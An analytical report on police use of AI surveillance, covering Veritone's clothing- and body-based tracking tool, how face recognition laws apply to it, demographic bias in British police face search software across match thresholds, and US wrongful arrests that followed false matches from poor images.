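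Other visible traits can stand in for a protected one, such as religion. In an invented example, a station's cameras record 10,000 people, 500 of whom belong to a religious minority. In that minority 40% wear a headscarf, compared with 1% of everyone else. A search for headscarves returns 200 members of the minority and 95 other people. The minority makes up 5% of the crowd but 68% of the results, although the software has no label for religion.

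If a witness saw a robber in a headscarf, searching footage for headscarves is reasonable, and an officer watching the tapes would look for the same thing. Software makes this search easy enough to run for minor offences, or with no offence at all, for instance to find out who attends a mosque or a demonstration.

Several of the traits Track uses can work in this way:

- Hair: braids, locs and tightly curled hair are far more common in some ethnic groups than in others. A network that saw few of these styles in training may also label them less reliably.
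- Dress: a turban, a skullcap or a long black coat and hat can indicate religion, and a uniform indicates a job.
- Body size and accessories: unusual height or weight can result from a medical condition, and a search for a walking stick or a wheelchair is close to a search for disability.
- Apparent sex: the software judges by appearance, so it may mislabel women with short hair, men with long hair and transgender people.

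Mislabelling can also harm people by making them harder to find. Veritone's product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, advertises Track for finding missing people within the first 48 hours. If the software labels a missing girl with cropped hair as male, a search for girls may leave out the footage that shows where she went.

Distinctive dress can make a person easier or harder to track, depending on the neighbourhood. Track should easily follow the only woman in a face veil on a street, because she stands out like the goalkeepers in the football test. In a district where many women wear one, it may mistake one woman for another, and the veil hides the features a reviewer would need to correct the error.

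Poverty may also make people easier to track. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that somebody who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has the same profile every day. By this reasoning, people who own few clothes, including many who are homeless, would remain traceable for weeks, while someone with a full wardrobe would be hard to follow after a day.

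These are inferences from how such software works, not measured effects. MIT Technology Review gives no error rate for Track, overall or by group, and cites no independent test of its accuracy or fairness. The closest evidence is the test of re-identification networks on BRIAR footage, where distance and changed clothes kept accuracy low. Track's usual task, following someone through one afternoon in the same clothes, is much easier. Track could therefore be quite accurate within a day and poor across days, but a police department would want error rates for both uses before relying on it.

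### Veritone's case and the ACLU's objections

Steelberg is open about Track being a response to restrictions on face recognition. He said the idea was to ask how to help identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Track also works when a suspect's face is hidden or turned away, so it is useful even where face recognition is legal. Gacek calls it a "culling tool" that picks out the important parts of long videos and denies that it is for general surveillance.

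This is a serious argument, because investigators already watch hours of footage by hand, and they get tired and miss things. Veritone also claims that describing people by clothes, piercings and shoes reduces concerns about privacy. Compared with an officer watching the same recordings, Track may well expose fewer bystanders to view.

Steelberg also hopes that Track is clearing innocent people as often as it helps catch guilty ones. It could clear a suspect by finding them on another street at the time of the crime, for example. He mentioned several ongoing cases with evidence from Track but could not name them, so there is no public record of how often it clears people. That will also depend on who can run the search. Police have reason to look for sightings that support their theory, and a defence lawyer can't look for sightings that contradict it without access to both the software and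 the footage.

The ACLU learned of Track from the magazine and called it the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen used at scale in the United States. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, agreed that the tool would help police solve some crimes but called it "potentially authoritarian". He thought Veritone's federal customers were particularly likely to abuse it, at a time when the government was increasing its monitoring of immigrants, students and protesters.

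Wessler's objection is about scale. Unlike face recognition, Track does not need footage with clear faces, so recordings that police previously had no reason to collect become worth searching. He slightly overstates the change when he says this gives officers an ability that none ever had before, since a large team of detectives could always trace one suspect across a city's cameras. But that took so much work that they did it only for serious crimes, and Track removes most of that work.

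The two sides disagree mainly about whether following an unnamed person is less intrusive than identifying someone. The difference is smaller than Veritone suggests, because a timeline offers many ways to identify the person. It may end at a front door or a parked car, or include one frame of the person looking into the camera. Police can run that frame through face recognition where the law permits it. Government Technology reports that investigators can also base alerts and photo arrays (the sets of pictures police show to witnesses) on the traits Track finds.

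### Whether US and European law covers it

In June 2025, Marketplace reported that at least a dozen US states had laws limiting face recognition and that there was no federal regulation. Maine and Montana sharply restrict police use, and San Francisco and Oakland ban it almost completely.

Many of these laws cover only identification from the face. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance covers automated processes that help to identify someone from that person's face, and Maine's 2021 law refers to the physical characteristics of the face. A tool that ignores faces falls outside both definitions. San Francisco's ordinance still regulates such a tool under separate, milder rules for surveillance technology in general, which are broad enough to include Track.

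It is unclear whether Track ignores faces. Veritone describes the technology as looking at "the entire person as an object", and a picture of an entire person usually includes the face. Unless the software blanks out the face, the network receives those pixels and may learn from them. Veritone could settle the question by blurring every face before the comparison. Dietlmeier and colleagues found that blurring hardly lowers the accuracy of re-identification, so Track should lose little accuracy.

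It is less clear whether laws that refer to biometric data cover Track. Wessler says the term usually means things that people can't change, such as faces, gait and fingerprints, and excludes clothing. Body size and height fall in between. Gacek told StateScoop that Track uses height, along with distinguishing marks. In Illinois, where Veritone has customers, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, and expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. The act applies to private companies and not police forces, but a police law with the same definition would not cover Track.

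So Track probably falls outside most American limits on face recognition. The magazine's headline says the software is helping police get round bans, but the article concludes that it is unclear whether any place with a ban has adopted it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a wider definition. It defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of physical, physiological, behavioural or psychological features to establish who somebody is, by comparing them with biometric data in a database. The Act's preamble gives body shape, gait and posture as examples of such features. A BRIAR-style search for a named person by build would therefore count, even if the face never appeared.

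There would still be two arguments that Track falls outside. A coat is not a feature of the human body, and linking sightings of an unnamed man does not by itself identify him. The second argument is weaker when police already have a named suspect and start the search from a picture of that person.

The Act also regulates biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into categories by their biometric data. The preamble's examples include sex, age and hair colour. Searching by apparent sex or hair could therefore count as biometric categorisation. Searching for a headscarf probably would not, because a scarf is not biometric data, although it may reveal religion more reliably than any bodily feature.

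### Britain's proposed framework

The British government has asked whether the law should cover searches based on clothing. The Home Office's consultation paper (2025) distinguished biometric technologies from "inferential" ones, which interpret emotions or actions, and from object recognition, which finds things such as hats, bags and vehicles. In its example of object recognition, which resembles the use Track is sold for, police search hundreds of hours of recordings from a high street to trace the route of a violent suspect in a jacket of a particular colour and style.

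Track does not fit neatly into any of these groups, because searching for a jacket is object recognition but body size is a characteristic of the person. British law defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that "allows or confirms the unique identification" of that person. Body size alone does not uniquely identify anyone, but an embedding that combines build, hair and height might. A court could then disagree with Veritone's statement that Track uses no biometric data.

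Some respondents wanted the law to have a broad scope. The Local Government Association answered yes to the question about clothing and belongings. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed defining the scope by what a tool does, such as identifying, matching or monitoring people, whatever technology it uses. Under that definition, Veritone could not avoid the law by tracking people without using their faces.

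William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, took a similar position in *Home Office Consultation*. He asked for a framework that covers more than biometric identification, including the identification and tracking of objects. He warned that narrow definitions could backfire because new systems are likely to combine several technologies. He also wanted Parliament to prohibit any activity the framework did not list, and to exclude technologies without solid scientific evidence. A supplier would then have to prove that its product works before police could use it, which is the reverse of Track's position in the United States.

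The government replied on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would include the proposal, which applies to police and other public bodies in England and Wales. A code of practice would set standards for these bodies, and businesses would have a separate code.

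The introduction to the response does not define "similar technologies", but it refers to "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". The term "overt surveillance technologies" is broad enough to include a clothing search. The wording of the bill will determine whether police need specific legal powers to run one.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), published on 17 November, Webster welcomed the plan and its extension beyond the police. He said Parliament must be able to add technologies later, partly because AI video analysis will greatly change what ordinary cameras can do. He also listed what was missing, including how officials will judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, who will decide whether a technology is effective and acceptable, and whether the new oversight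 body will have enough resources.

That body could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using a technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Home Office also promises independent tests for bias by age, gender or race in any technology that law enforcement uses. That list is too short for searches by body and clothing because it omits religion and disability. A test limited to it could pass a system that constantly confuses women in headscarves with one another or loses track of people in wheelchairs.

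## The British police database: poor images, lower thresholds and unequal false matches

British police search for faces in the Police National Database with a tool that an independent laboratory has tested for differences by age, gender and ethnicity. The results, which the Home Office published in December 2025, show large gaps between groups at some thresholds. By then, police chiefs had known of the gaps for more than a year. They had raised the threshold to reduce them, then reversed the change when forces complained that searches were producing fewer leads.

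### From crime-scene image to investigating officer

The Police National Database pools intelligence from all 43 forces in England and Wales, and from Scottish, Northern Irish and national agencies. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, the database went live in 2011, gained a face search in 2013 and received upgraded search software in 2021. The company Cognitec supplies the software. The reference database for face searches holds about 19 million custody images, which police take of people they detain at a station.

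A search runs as follows:

1. Investigators obtain a picture of an unknown person, typically from a security camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media account.
2. A trained operator submits it as the probe image. If the software cannot find the eyes, the operator can mark them by hand and run the search again.
3. The software compares the face with the custody images and returns a candidate list, limited by a maximum length and a threshold.
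4. The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and rejects them or confirms one.
5. An investigating officer reviews a confirmed match again and looks for other evidence.

Police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence. Forces and agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, some far more than others. In 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police in London ran 31,078, Greater Manchester Police 5,290 and Police Scotland 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025).

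### The laboratory's test of the Cognitec software

The National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. The team took custody-style portraits, phone pictures like those an officer might take on the street, and pictures with an ordinary digital camera, and the volunteers took selfies. The laboratory filled the rest of the reference database with about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. "Asian" here means mainly people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

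The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches after removing the volunteer's own portrait, so any match was false. The table converts the results into counts per 1,000 searches, grouped by the person in the probe image.

| Person in the probe image | In the database, missed at 0.9 | In the database, missed at 0.8 | Not in the database, falsely matched at 0.8 | Not in the database, falsely matched at 0.7 |
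|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 81 | 10 | 27 | 326 |
| Asian | 21 | 6 | 40 | 437 |
| Black | 131 | 8 | 55 | 510 |
| White | 87 | 13 | 0.4 | 116 |
| Black women | 99 | 6 | 99 | 716 |
| Black men | 170 | 11 | 4 | 268 |
| White women | 79 | 14 | 1 | 149 |
| White men | 95 | 12 | 0 | 84 |

At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches in any group, and the software found 91.9% of the people it should have found. At 0.8 it found 99.0%, but about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else. For Black men, it was one in 250. Reporting only the average for Black people, 5.5%, would hide that difference. Among Asian people, men had more false matches than women, though that gap may be due to chance.

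The rate of false matches also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.8, they occurred in 52 of 1,000 searches for people aged 21 to 29 and in 1 of 1,000 for people over 41.

At the strict threshold of 0.9, the software also missed Black people more often than white people, and white people more often than Asian people. These misses matter most when police are trying to identify a missing person or a body.

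Press reports often mention that Black women had almost 100 times as many false matches as white women. That ratio, measured at a threshold of 0.8, is uncertain because the rate for white women was only 0.1%, with a standard error just as large. One more false match among white women could have halved the ratio. The difference between the two groups, about 98 searches per 1,000, is more reliable. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio falls to about 5, but the difference grows to 567 per 1,000.

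### Who ends up on the candidate list

In a database search, a false match affects the person whose custody image the software returns. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the mix of people police search for also affects who is falsely matched. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. The next table applies the laboratory's percentages to 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database and counts only the top candidate.

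| Group | Share of arrests in these six groups | Top candidates with no threshold | Top candidates at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 40 | 5 |
| Asian men | 7% | 190 | 35 |
| Black women | 1% | 40 | 12 |
| Black men | 9% | 100 | 21 |
| White women | 13% | 160 | 18 |
| White men | 69% | 470 | 38 |

The threshold reduces false candidates in every group, but least for Black women, whose count falls by about 70%, compared with 92% for white men. Black women make up 1% of these arrests but 9% of the remaining false candidates, and Asian men make up 7% of arrests but 27% of those candidates.

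Part of this imbalance comes from the test database, which held equal numbers from all six groups. The real police database presumably contains far more white men, so more of its false candidates would be white men. The laboratory also points out that the choice of probe images can affect the balance more than the algorithm's bias does.

### Clear faces and a small database

Every photograph in the test showed the whole face, in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Only the selfies could be taken at an angle. If an officer-style phone picture was blurred or showed the volunteer blinking, the photographer replaced it with another. In Geradts's simulated CCTV stills, the entire face was only about 64 or 32 pixels wide.

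The test therefore does not measure accuracy on CCTV stills, turned heads or covered faces, although police obviously submit such pictures. It includes nothing like a doorbell picture of Ben in profile. The test pictures were still less uniform than passport photographs, because lighting and expression varied and volunteers could wear sunglasses and sun hats.

The Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches. That is correct for these photographs, but it would be misleading to expect the same from security camera footage. The Home Office has refused to disclose the setting. In the laboratory's results, the software returned the true match in 99.0% of searches at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, so police were probably using about 0.8 or lower, the range in which the groups differed most clearly.

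Database size is another reason for caution, because the real database has about 100 times as many images as the test database. At a threshold of 0.85, the software falsely matched 0.2% of people who were not in the test database. If each comparison carried the same independent risk, that rate would rise to about 19% with the real database's 19 million images. The true figure will differ because the real database has a different mix of people and the risks may not be independent.

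The same caution applies to the result at 0.9. The 3,914 searches produced no false matches, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300, and the searches involved only 401 people. On a database 100 times the size, even a much lower rate could produce regular false matches.

### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Wilding and Boffey made the dispute over the threshold public in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian* that drew on internal police documents. Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences between groups were much smaller.

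The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias by race, age and gender. It also described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and reported forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

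Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the tool is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and noted that false matches waste police time too.

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It also said people are involved at every step and that trained officers review results before anyone acts on them. Police reissued their training and guidance after the test.

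Human review is a safeguard, and operators probably reject most false candidates, but the laboratory did not test how well they do so. Review also does not remove the inequality, because officers will examine more innocent Black women than innocent white women if the software keeps suggesting more of them. Even if operators wrongly confirmed the same small share of false candidates in every group, the groups with the most false candidates would have the most people wrongly confirmed.

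By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but they can report only the wrongful arrests they know about. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match.

According to a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final report dates from April 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, about a week before its public response. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing", given the regulator's frequent contact with the Home Office and police.

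Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men and differences between racial groups, although the 2021 upgrade had produced seven times as many correct matches. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police were using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. If so, police could have had a fairer version without changing supplier, but the laboratory tested only the version in use.

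### Why poor images push thresholds down

Poor images probably add to the pressure to set a low threshold. This is an inference from how similarity scores behave, because the laboratory did not test such images. It does note that scores can change with image quality and that users may have to adjust the threshold as a result.

A blurred or turned face usually gets a lower match score against the right person's custody image. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, 300 with clear photographs and 700 with CCTV stills (the figures for the stills are invented).

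| Correct matches | Clear photographs (300) | CCTV stills (700) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 276 (92%) | 70 (10%) | 346 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 297 (99%) | 315 (45%) | 612 |

Lowering the threshold gains 266 correct matches, 245 of them from the stills, so a force that works mainly with CCTV has a strong reason to want the lower setting. The strict threshold would have lost few correct matches on clear photographs. If the lower one applies to every search, clear photographs of people who are not in the database also produce false matches, at the unequal rates that the laboratory measured.

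The obvious remedy is to set a stricter threshold for clear images and a looser one for poor images. This would remove the avoidable false matches from clear images but would not solve the problem for poor-quality stills, for which no one has published this software's error rates by group. Grother reported that turned heads and tiny faces can also raise the similarity scores between different people, so a low threshold may let through more false matches from poor images than the test suggests.

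Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 of every 100 correct matches in the laboratory's test, but the share of real searches that returned someone fell from 56% to 14%. Many correct matches may have scored below the new threshold because the images were poor. Or most of the lost candidates may have been the wrong people, in which case the higher threshold mainly saved officers work.

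Both effects probably played a part. Wilding and Boffey report no figures that separate them, such as the number of matches that officers confirmed before and after the change. Without such figures, the forces' complaint shows that they lost candidates, but not how many offenders they failed to identify.

Reference images can be poor as well. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports on the same Scottish review that gives the search volumes. The review found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody images Scottish police collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. The 2% in the headline is far below the English-led figures of 56% and 14%, but the rates may count different things, such as confirmed rather than possible matches. Police could easily improve custody photographs because they control the camera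 and lighting, and better photographs would raise the scores of true matches without any change to the threshold.

### Idemia, the intended replacement

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the same test on the intended replacement, from the French company Idemia. Idemia uses a different scale, on which the lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. At any threshold between the two, such as 3,500, the software found everyone in the database and matched nobody falsely, so there was no difference between groups.

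The one exception was a pair of identical twins, whom the laboratory left out of the false match figures. Their scores against each other were as high as those for two pictures of the same person.

Differences did appear outside that range. The next table compares the two systems at thresholds with a similar overall rate of false matches.

| False matches per 1,000 searches for people not in the database | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
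|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27 | 20 |
| Asian | 40 | 24 |
| Black | 55 | 24 |
| White | 0.4 | 15 |
| Black women | 99 | 38 |
| White women | 1 | 11 |

Idemia's errors were much more even across groups. Black women still had the most false matches, but the differences between groups at this threshold were not statistically significant. When the laboratory set the threshold so high that the software missed 5% of people overall, the software missed Black women about twice as often as Black men (9.8% against 4.7%).

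This is strong evidence that Idemia's algorithm is better than the old one on clear photographs. But a perfect result on this test doesn't show how the algorithm would perform in harder conditions. Poor probe images would lower the scores of true matches, and a database of 19 million would raise the highest scores among strangers. If the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 closes, no threshold will prevent both false matches and missed matches, and police will again have to choose which error to accept.

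The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will be based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that accuracy and fairness will be monitored in use. It also lets police change the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that find the recommended threshold too strict could therefore ask for a lower one, as they did in 2024.

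It is unclear whether the replacement has come into use since it was bought. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in operation early in 2026 and expected to bring it into service that year, as part of a new national face matching service. The results for Idemia may therefore not yet describe what happens in a police search.

### NEC, Corsight and the pause in Essex

The laboratory had built its photo set for an earlier study of NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. The Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding for that study in 2021, and the National Physical Laboratory (2023) published it as a test of three police uses. According to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, NeoFace showed no differences between groups in database searches or in searches with a picture an officer has just taken. With live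 cameras, the differences were not statistically significant at some settings.

NeoFace and Idemia both did well on the photographs that Cognitec's software had trouble with. The unequal false matches came from a particular algorithm at particular thresholds, and police could have avoided them by choosing differently. NeoFace's good result for database searches is limited in the same way as Idemia's, because both come from the same clear pictures.

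The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested Apollo 4, a version of Corsight's facial recognition system for live cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports a false positive rate of one in 5,700 with a watch list of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 with a list of 1,800. The rate was ten times as high with a list ten times as long, as the simple formula predicts.

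At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the system found 94% of the Black men on the list and 86% of the white men. The laboratory judged the differences by gender and ethnicity not statistically significant. Chance could therefore explain them, but this doesn't show that the system performs equally well for all groups. These figures can't be compared directly with Cognitec's, because live recognition is a different task with a much shorter list.

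Essex Police used Corsight's system on the street. The last deployment the force lists, its 77th, was on 26 August 2025, and it had paused live recognition by the time the ICO audited it that November. Biometric Update attributes the pause to early findings and not directly to criticism of the force's impact assessment. The pause does not stop database searches, which are a separate tool.

Wilding and Boffey report that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Errors like this can be counted because officers soon find out whether they have stopped the right person. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Calculating an equivalent figure for the Police National Database would require a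 record of what happened to every candidate an operator confirmed.

### What the police inspectorate found

After the test, the government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine database searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025 the inspectorate also urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition technology and not to close an investigation until they had compared its images with the available databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

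The inspection findings of November 2026 were critical. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face comparison software, puts the number of searches at 291,341 in the year to 31 March 2026. It reports four main criticisms:

- In some cases, officers relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks.
- Police did not always record their searches.
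- The algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.
- Forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted.

CaraComp has a commercial interest in the subject, and its account is second-hand. If the first criticism is right, it weakens the Home Office's main assurance, that human review keeps the algorithm's bias from influencing investigations. When officers accept suggested matches too readily, any imbalance in the candidate list carries over into the investigation.

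CaraComp also reports that 74% of the searches returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold change in 2024 and 14% under the stricter setting. These figures may not cover exactly the same searches. If they do, the software now returns possible matches more often than it did when police chiefs first decided that the threshold was too low.

*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), by the ICO, the data protection regulator, describes an audit of database searches at Leicestershire Police alongside the Essex audit, and reports both good practice and areas for improvement. In the ICO's research, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use of facial recognition, 35% named officer training and 33% named safeguards against bias. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster,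 2026) reports that in August the regulator called on forces to follow its recommendations.

Missing records make the government's question about harm difficult to answer. An inspector would need the probe image, the threshold, the candidate list and the reasons for the operator's choice to find out whether a poor image led officers to the wrong person. If the force kept none of these, an innocent person questioned by officers may never learn that a face search was the cause. Police could have avoided the risk of a false match for people whose custody images they should have deleted, because the software cannot return a photograph that is no longer in the database.

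## Wrongful arrests in the United States from poor or partial photographs

American police forces rarely count their false matches either. According to The New York Times' *How the N.Y.P.D.’s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man* (2025), the New York Police Department runs thousands of facial recognition searches a year but does not count how many succeed or fail. However, several people whom US police arrested after a false match have sued, and their lawsuits and lawyers have made public what the camera recorded, what the software returned and what officers did next.

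Much of this information comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, which give only one side's allegations. Some allegations are made "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff thinks they are true but may not yet have the evidence. A dropped criminal charge does not settle whether the face search was at fault, because prosecutors can drop a charge without any court deciding that question.

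### A hat, a shadow and a photograph of a screen

In October 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in Robert Williams's lawsuit over his arrest describes poorly lit footage in which a hat obscured the thief's face and the thief never looked directly into the camera. Face recognition software nevertheless returned Williams as a possible match. Garvie (2023) reports that detectives then asked a civilian who had not witnessed the theft to watch the footage and choose from a set of photographs. The civilian chose Williams, who spent 30 hours in jail in January 2020.

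More is known about the picture that led police to Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the man's picture reached the software in these steps:

1. The restaurant's camera recorded him at low resolution, with his face turned off-axis and partly in shadow.
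2. An officer photographed the computer screen with a phone instead of copying the video file, which added glare and distorted the colours.
3. The lead investigator sent these photographs to neighbouring agencies in a bulletin.
4. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office submitted them to a face recognition program without checking whether they were good enough.

The complaint quotes the investigator's notes as saying there was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. NIST warns that a similarity score is not a probability, so this does not mean that Dillon was 93% likely to be the man. The sergeant allegedly didn't say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored, so the investigator couldn't tell whether Dillon stood out or was one of many people with similar scores.

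Many strangers' images could easily have scored 93%. In 2022, at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search a system called FACES, which held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and Florida driving licence photographs. Suppose the sergeant used FACES, and that one stranger's image in a million would score 93% against a picture this poor. The search would then find about 38 such images.

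The investigator phoned Dillon on the day the result arrived. Dillon says he told the investigator that he was not involved, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working that night but was busy and had not seen or heard everything. She identified the man as number two, who was Dillon, and wrote that she was completely sure.

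According to the complaint, other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the man. The manager had called the man a regular customer, yet Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. The man also appeared to have ordered online or through an app, so McDonald's may have had his phone number or payment details, but police allegedly never asked for them.

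The number plate result is weak evidence, because Dillon could have come in another car or by roads without readers. The scar would have been decisive on a sharp picture, but might not show on this one. The point about the regular customer is the strongest, because Dillon lives a five-hour drive from the McDonald's and would not eat there regularly. The investigator allegedly left all three points out of the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the picture.

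A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors later dropped the charge, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes him as cleared. He sued the city, two officers and the sheriff in June 2026 and amended the complaint that July. The account of how the officers handled the picture remains an allegation.

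### Trevis Williams: the right hair and the wrong height

In February 2025 a woman told New York police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in the Manhattan building where she worked. Police arrested Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, two months later. The New York Times gives enough detail to compare him with the man she described.

| | The man the victim described | Trevis Williams |
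|---|---|---|
| Face and hair | Black, thick beard and moustache, braids | The same |
| Height | About 5 ft 6 in (168 cm) | 6 ft 2 in (188 cm) |
| Weight | About 160 lb (73 kg) | 230 lb (104 kg) |
| Work in February | Amazon deliveries near the building | A job in Connecticut with autistic adults |
| Place at the time of the crime | East 17th Street, Manhattan | About 12 miles away, according to his phone |

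The two men looked alike in the features that a face search and a mugshot show, but they differed in others, including height. The software scales every face to a standard size, so the embedding does not record how tall a person is. Williams's height was therefore information that was not already reflected in the match.

Height is much more useful for ruling a person out than for confirming a match. In an invented example, a witness would describe a man of 6 ft 2 in as 5 ft 6 in only once in 500 cases, but would describe one in 20 men in the general population that way. The likelihood ratio is 1/500 divided by 1/20, or 0.04, which divides the odds that the man is the culprit by 25. If the face match had made it 80% likely that Williams was the culprit, his height would reduce that to about 14%. If he had been 5 ft 6 in, and the witness had a one in four chance of giving that height, the ratio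 would have been only 5, because many other men are that height.

Witnesses do misjudge height, especially from a glimpse, and this victim saw the man reflected in a hallway mirror during the crime. But she had also seen him earlier, when he lingered in the building. Police had surveillance video too, and if it showed him beside a door frame, they could have used the frame to measure his height. Weight is weaker evidence than height because it changes and a thick coat can disguise it, but police should still have questioned a 70-pound difference.

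The police section responsible for face searches had initially found no match, according to *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, a letter to the department's inspector general from The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represented Williams. A few hours later, the detective recorded a possible match from another unit, in the Intelligence Division. Legal Aid does not know whether that unit searched different photographs, changed the picture or used other software. Searching again by any of these methods has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for a match, because it may find the culprit but also adds to the chance of matching a stranger.

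These accounts do not describe the angle of the man's face in the probe image. ZME Science's *NYC man was jailed for days because of a blurry CCTV image* calls the picture blurry, so the case involves a poor photograph, but it is unclear whether the photograph was also partial.

The examiner's report listed Williams as a "possible match", with a warning that this was not probable cause, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest. Detectives then showed the victim his photograph among six, all of Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and the victim chose Williams. In April, officers caught Williams entering the subway through an exit gate and found that detectives wanted to question him.

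Williams told police he had started delivering for Amazon on 1 April, nearly two months after the crime, and invited them to check his employment records. The police spokesman later cited his Amazon work as part of the case against him. Police never asked Amazon who had been delivering to the building in February, although the company says it would have cooperated.

Williams spent more than two days in jail. Prosecutors dismissed the case in July 2025, before his lawyers could present the phone data in court. In *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, Cranmore (2025) reports that Williams had been applying to become a prison officer and that the arrest froze his application. The police department, which has closed the case, denies that the technology has caused false arrests and says the victim's identification gave it grounds to charge him.

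### Why a witness who picks the lookalike adds little

The victim's identification would have been a separate piece of evidence if detectives had found Williams through something unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint.

A face search selects people who resemble the culprit, so if the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is an innocent lookalike. Police then add photographs of other people, called fillers, to make an array. As Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* explains, they choose fillers who resemble the candidate, not the culprit. The fillers therefore usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does, and an honest witness with an accurate memory will tend to pick the candidate, even if the candidate is innocent.

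In this invented example, other evidence has made it 50% likely that the suspect is guilty before the witness sees the array.

| How police found the suspect | Witness picks a guilty suspect | Witness picks an innocent suspect | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through a number plate | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |
| Through a face search | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |

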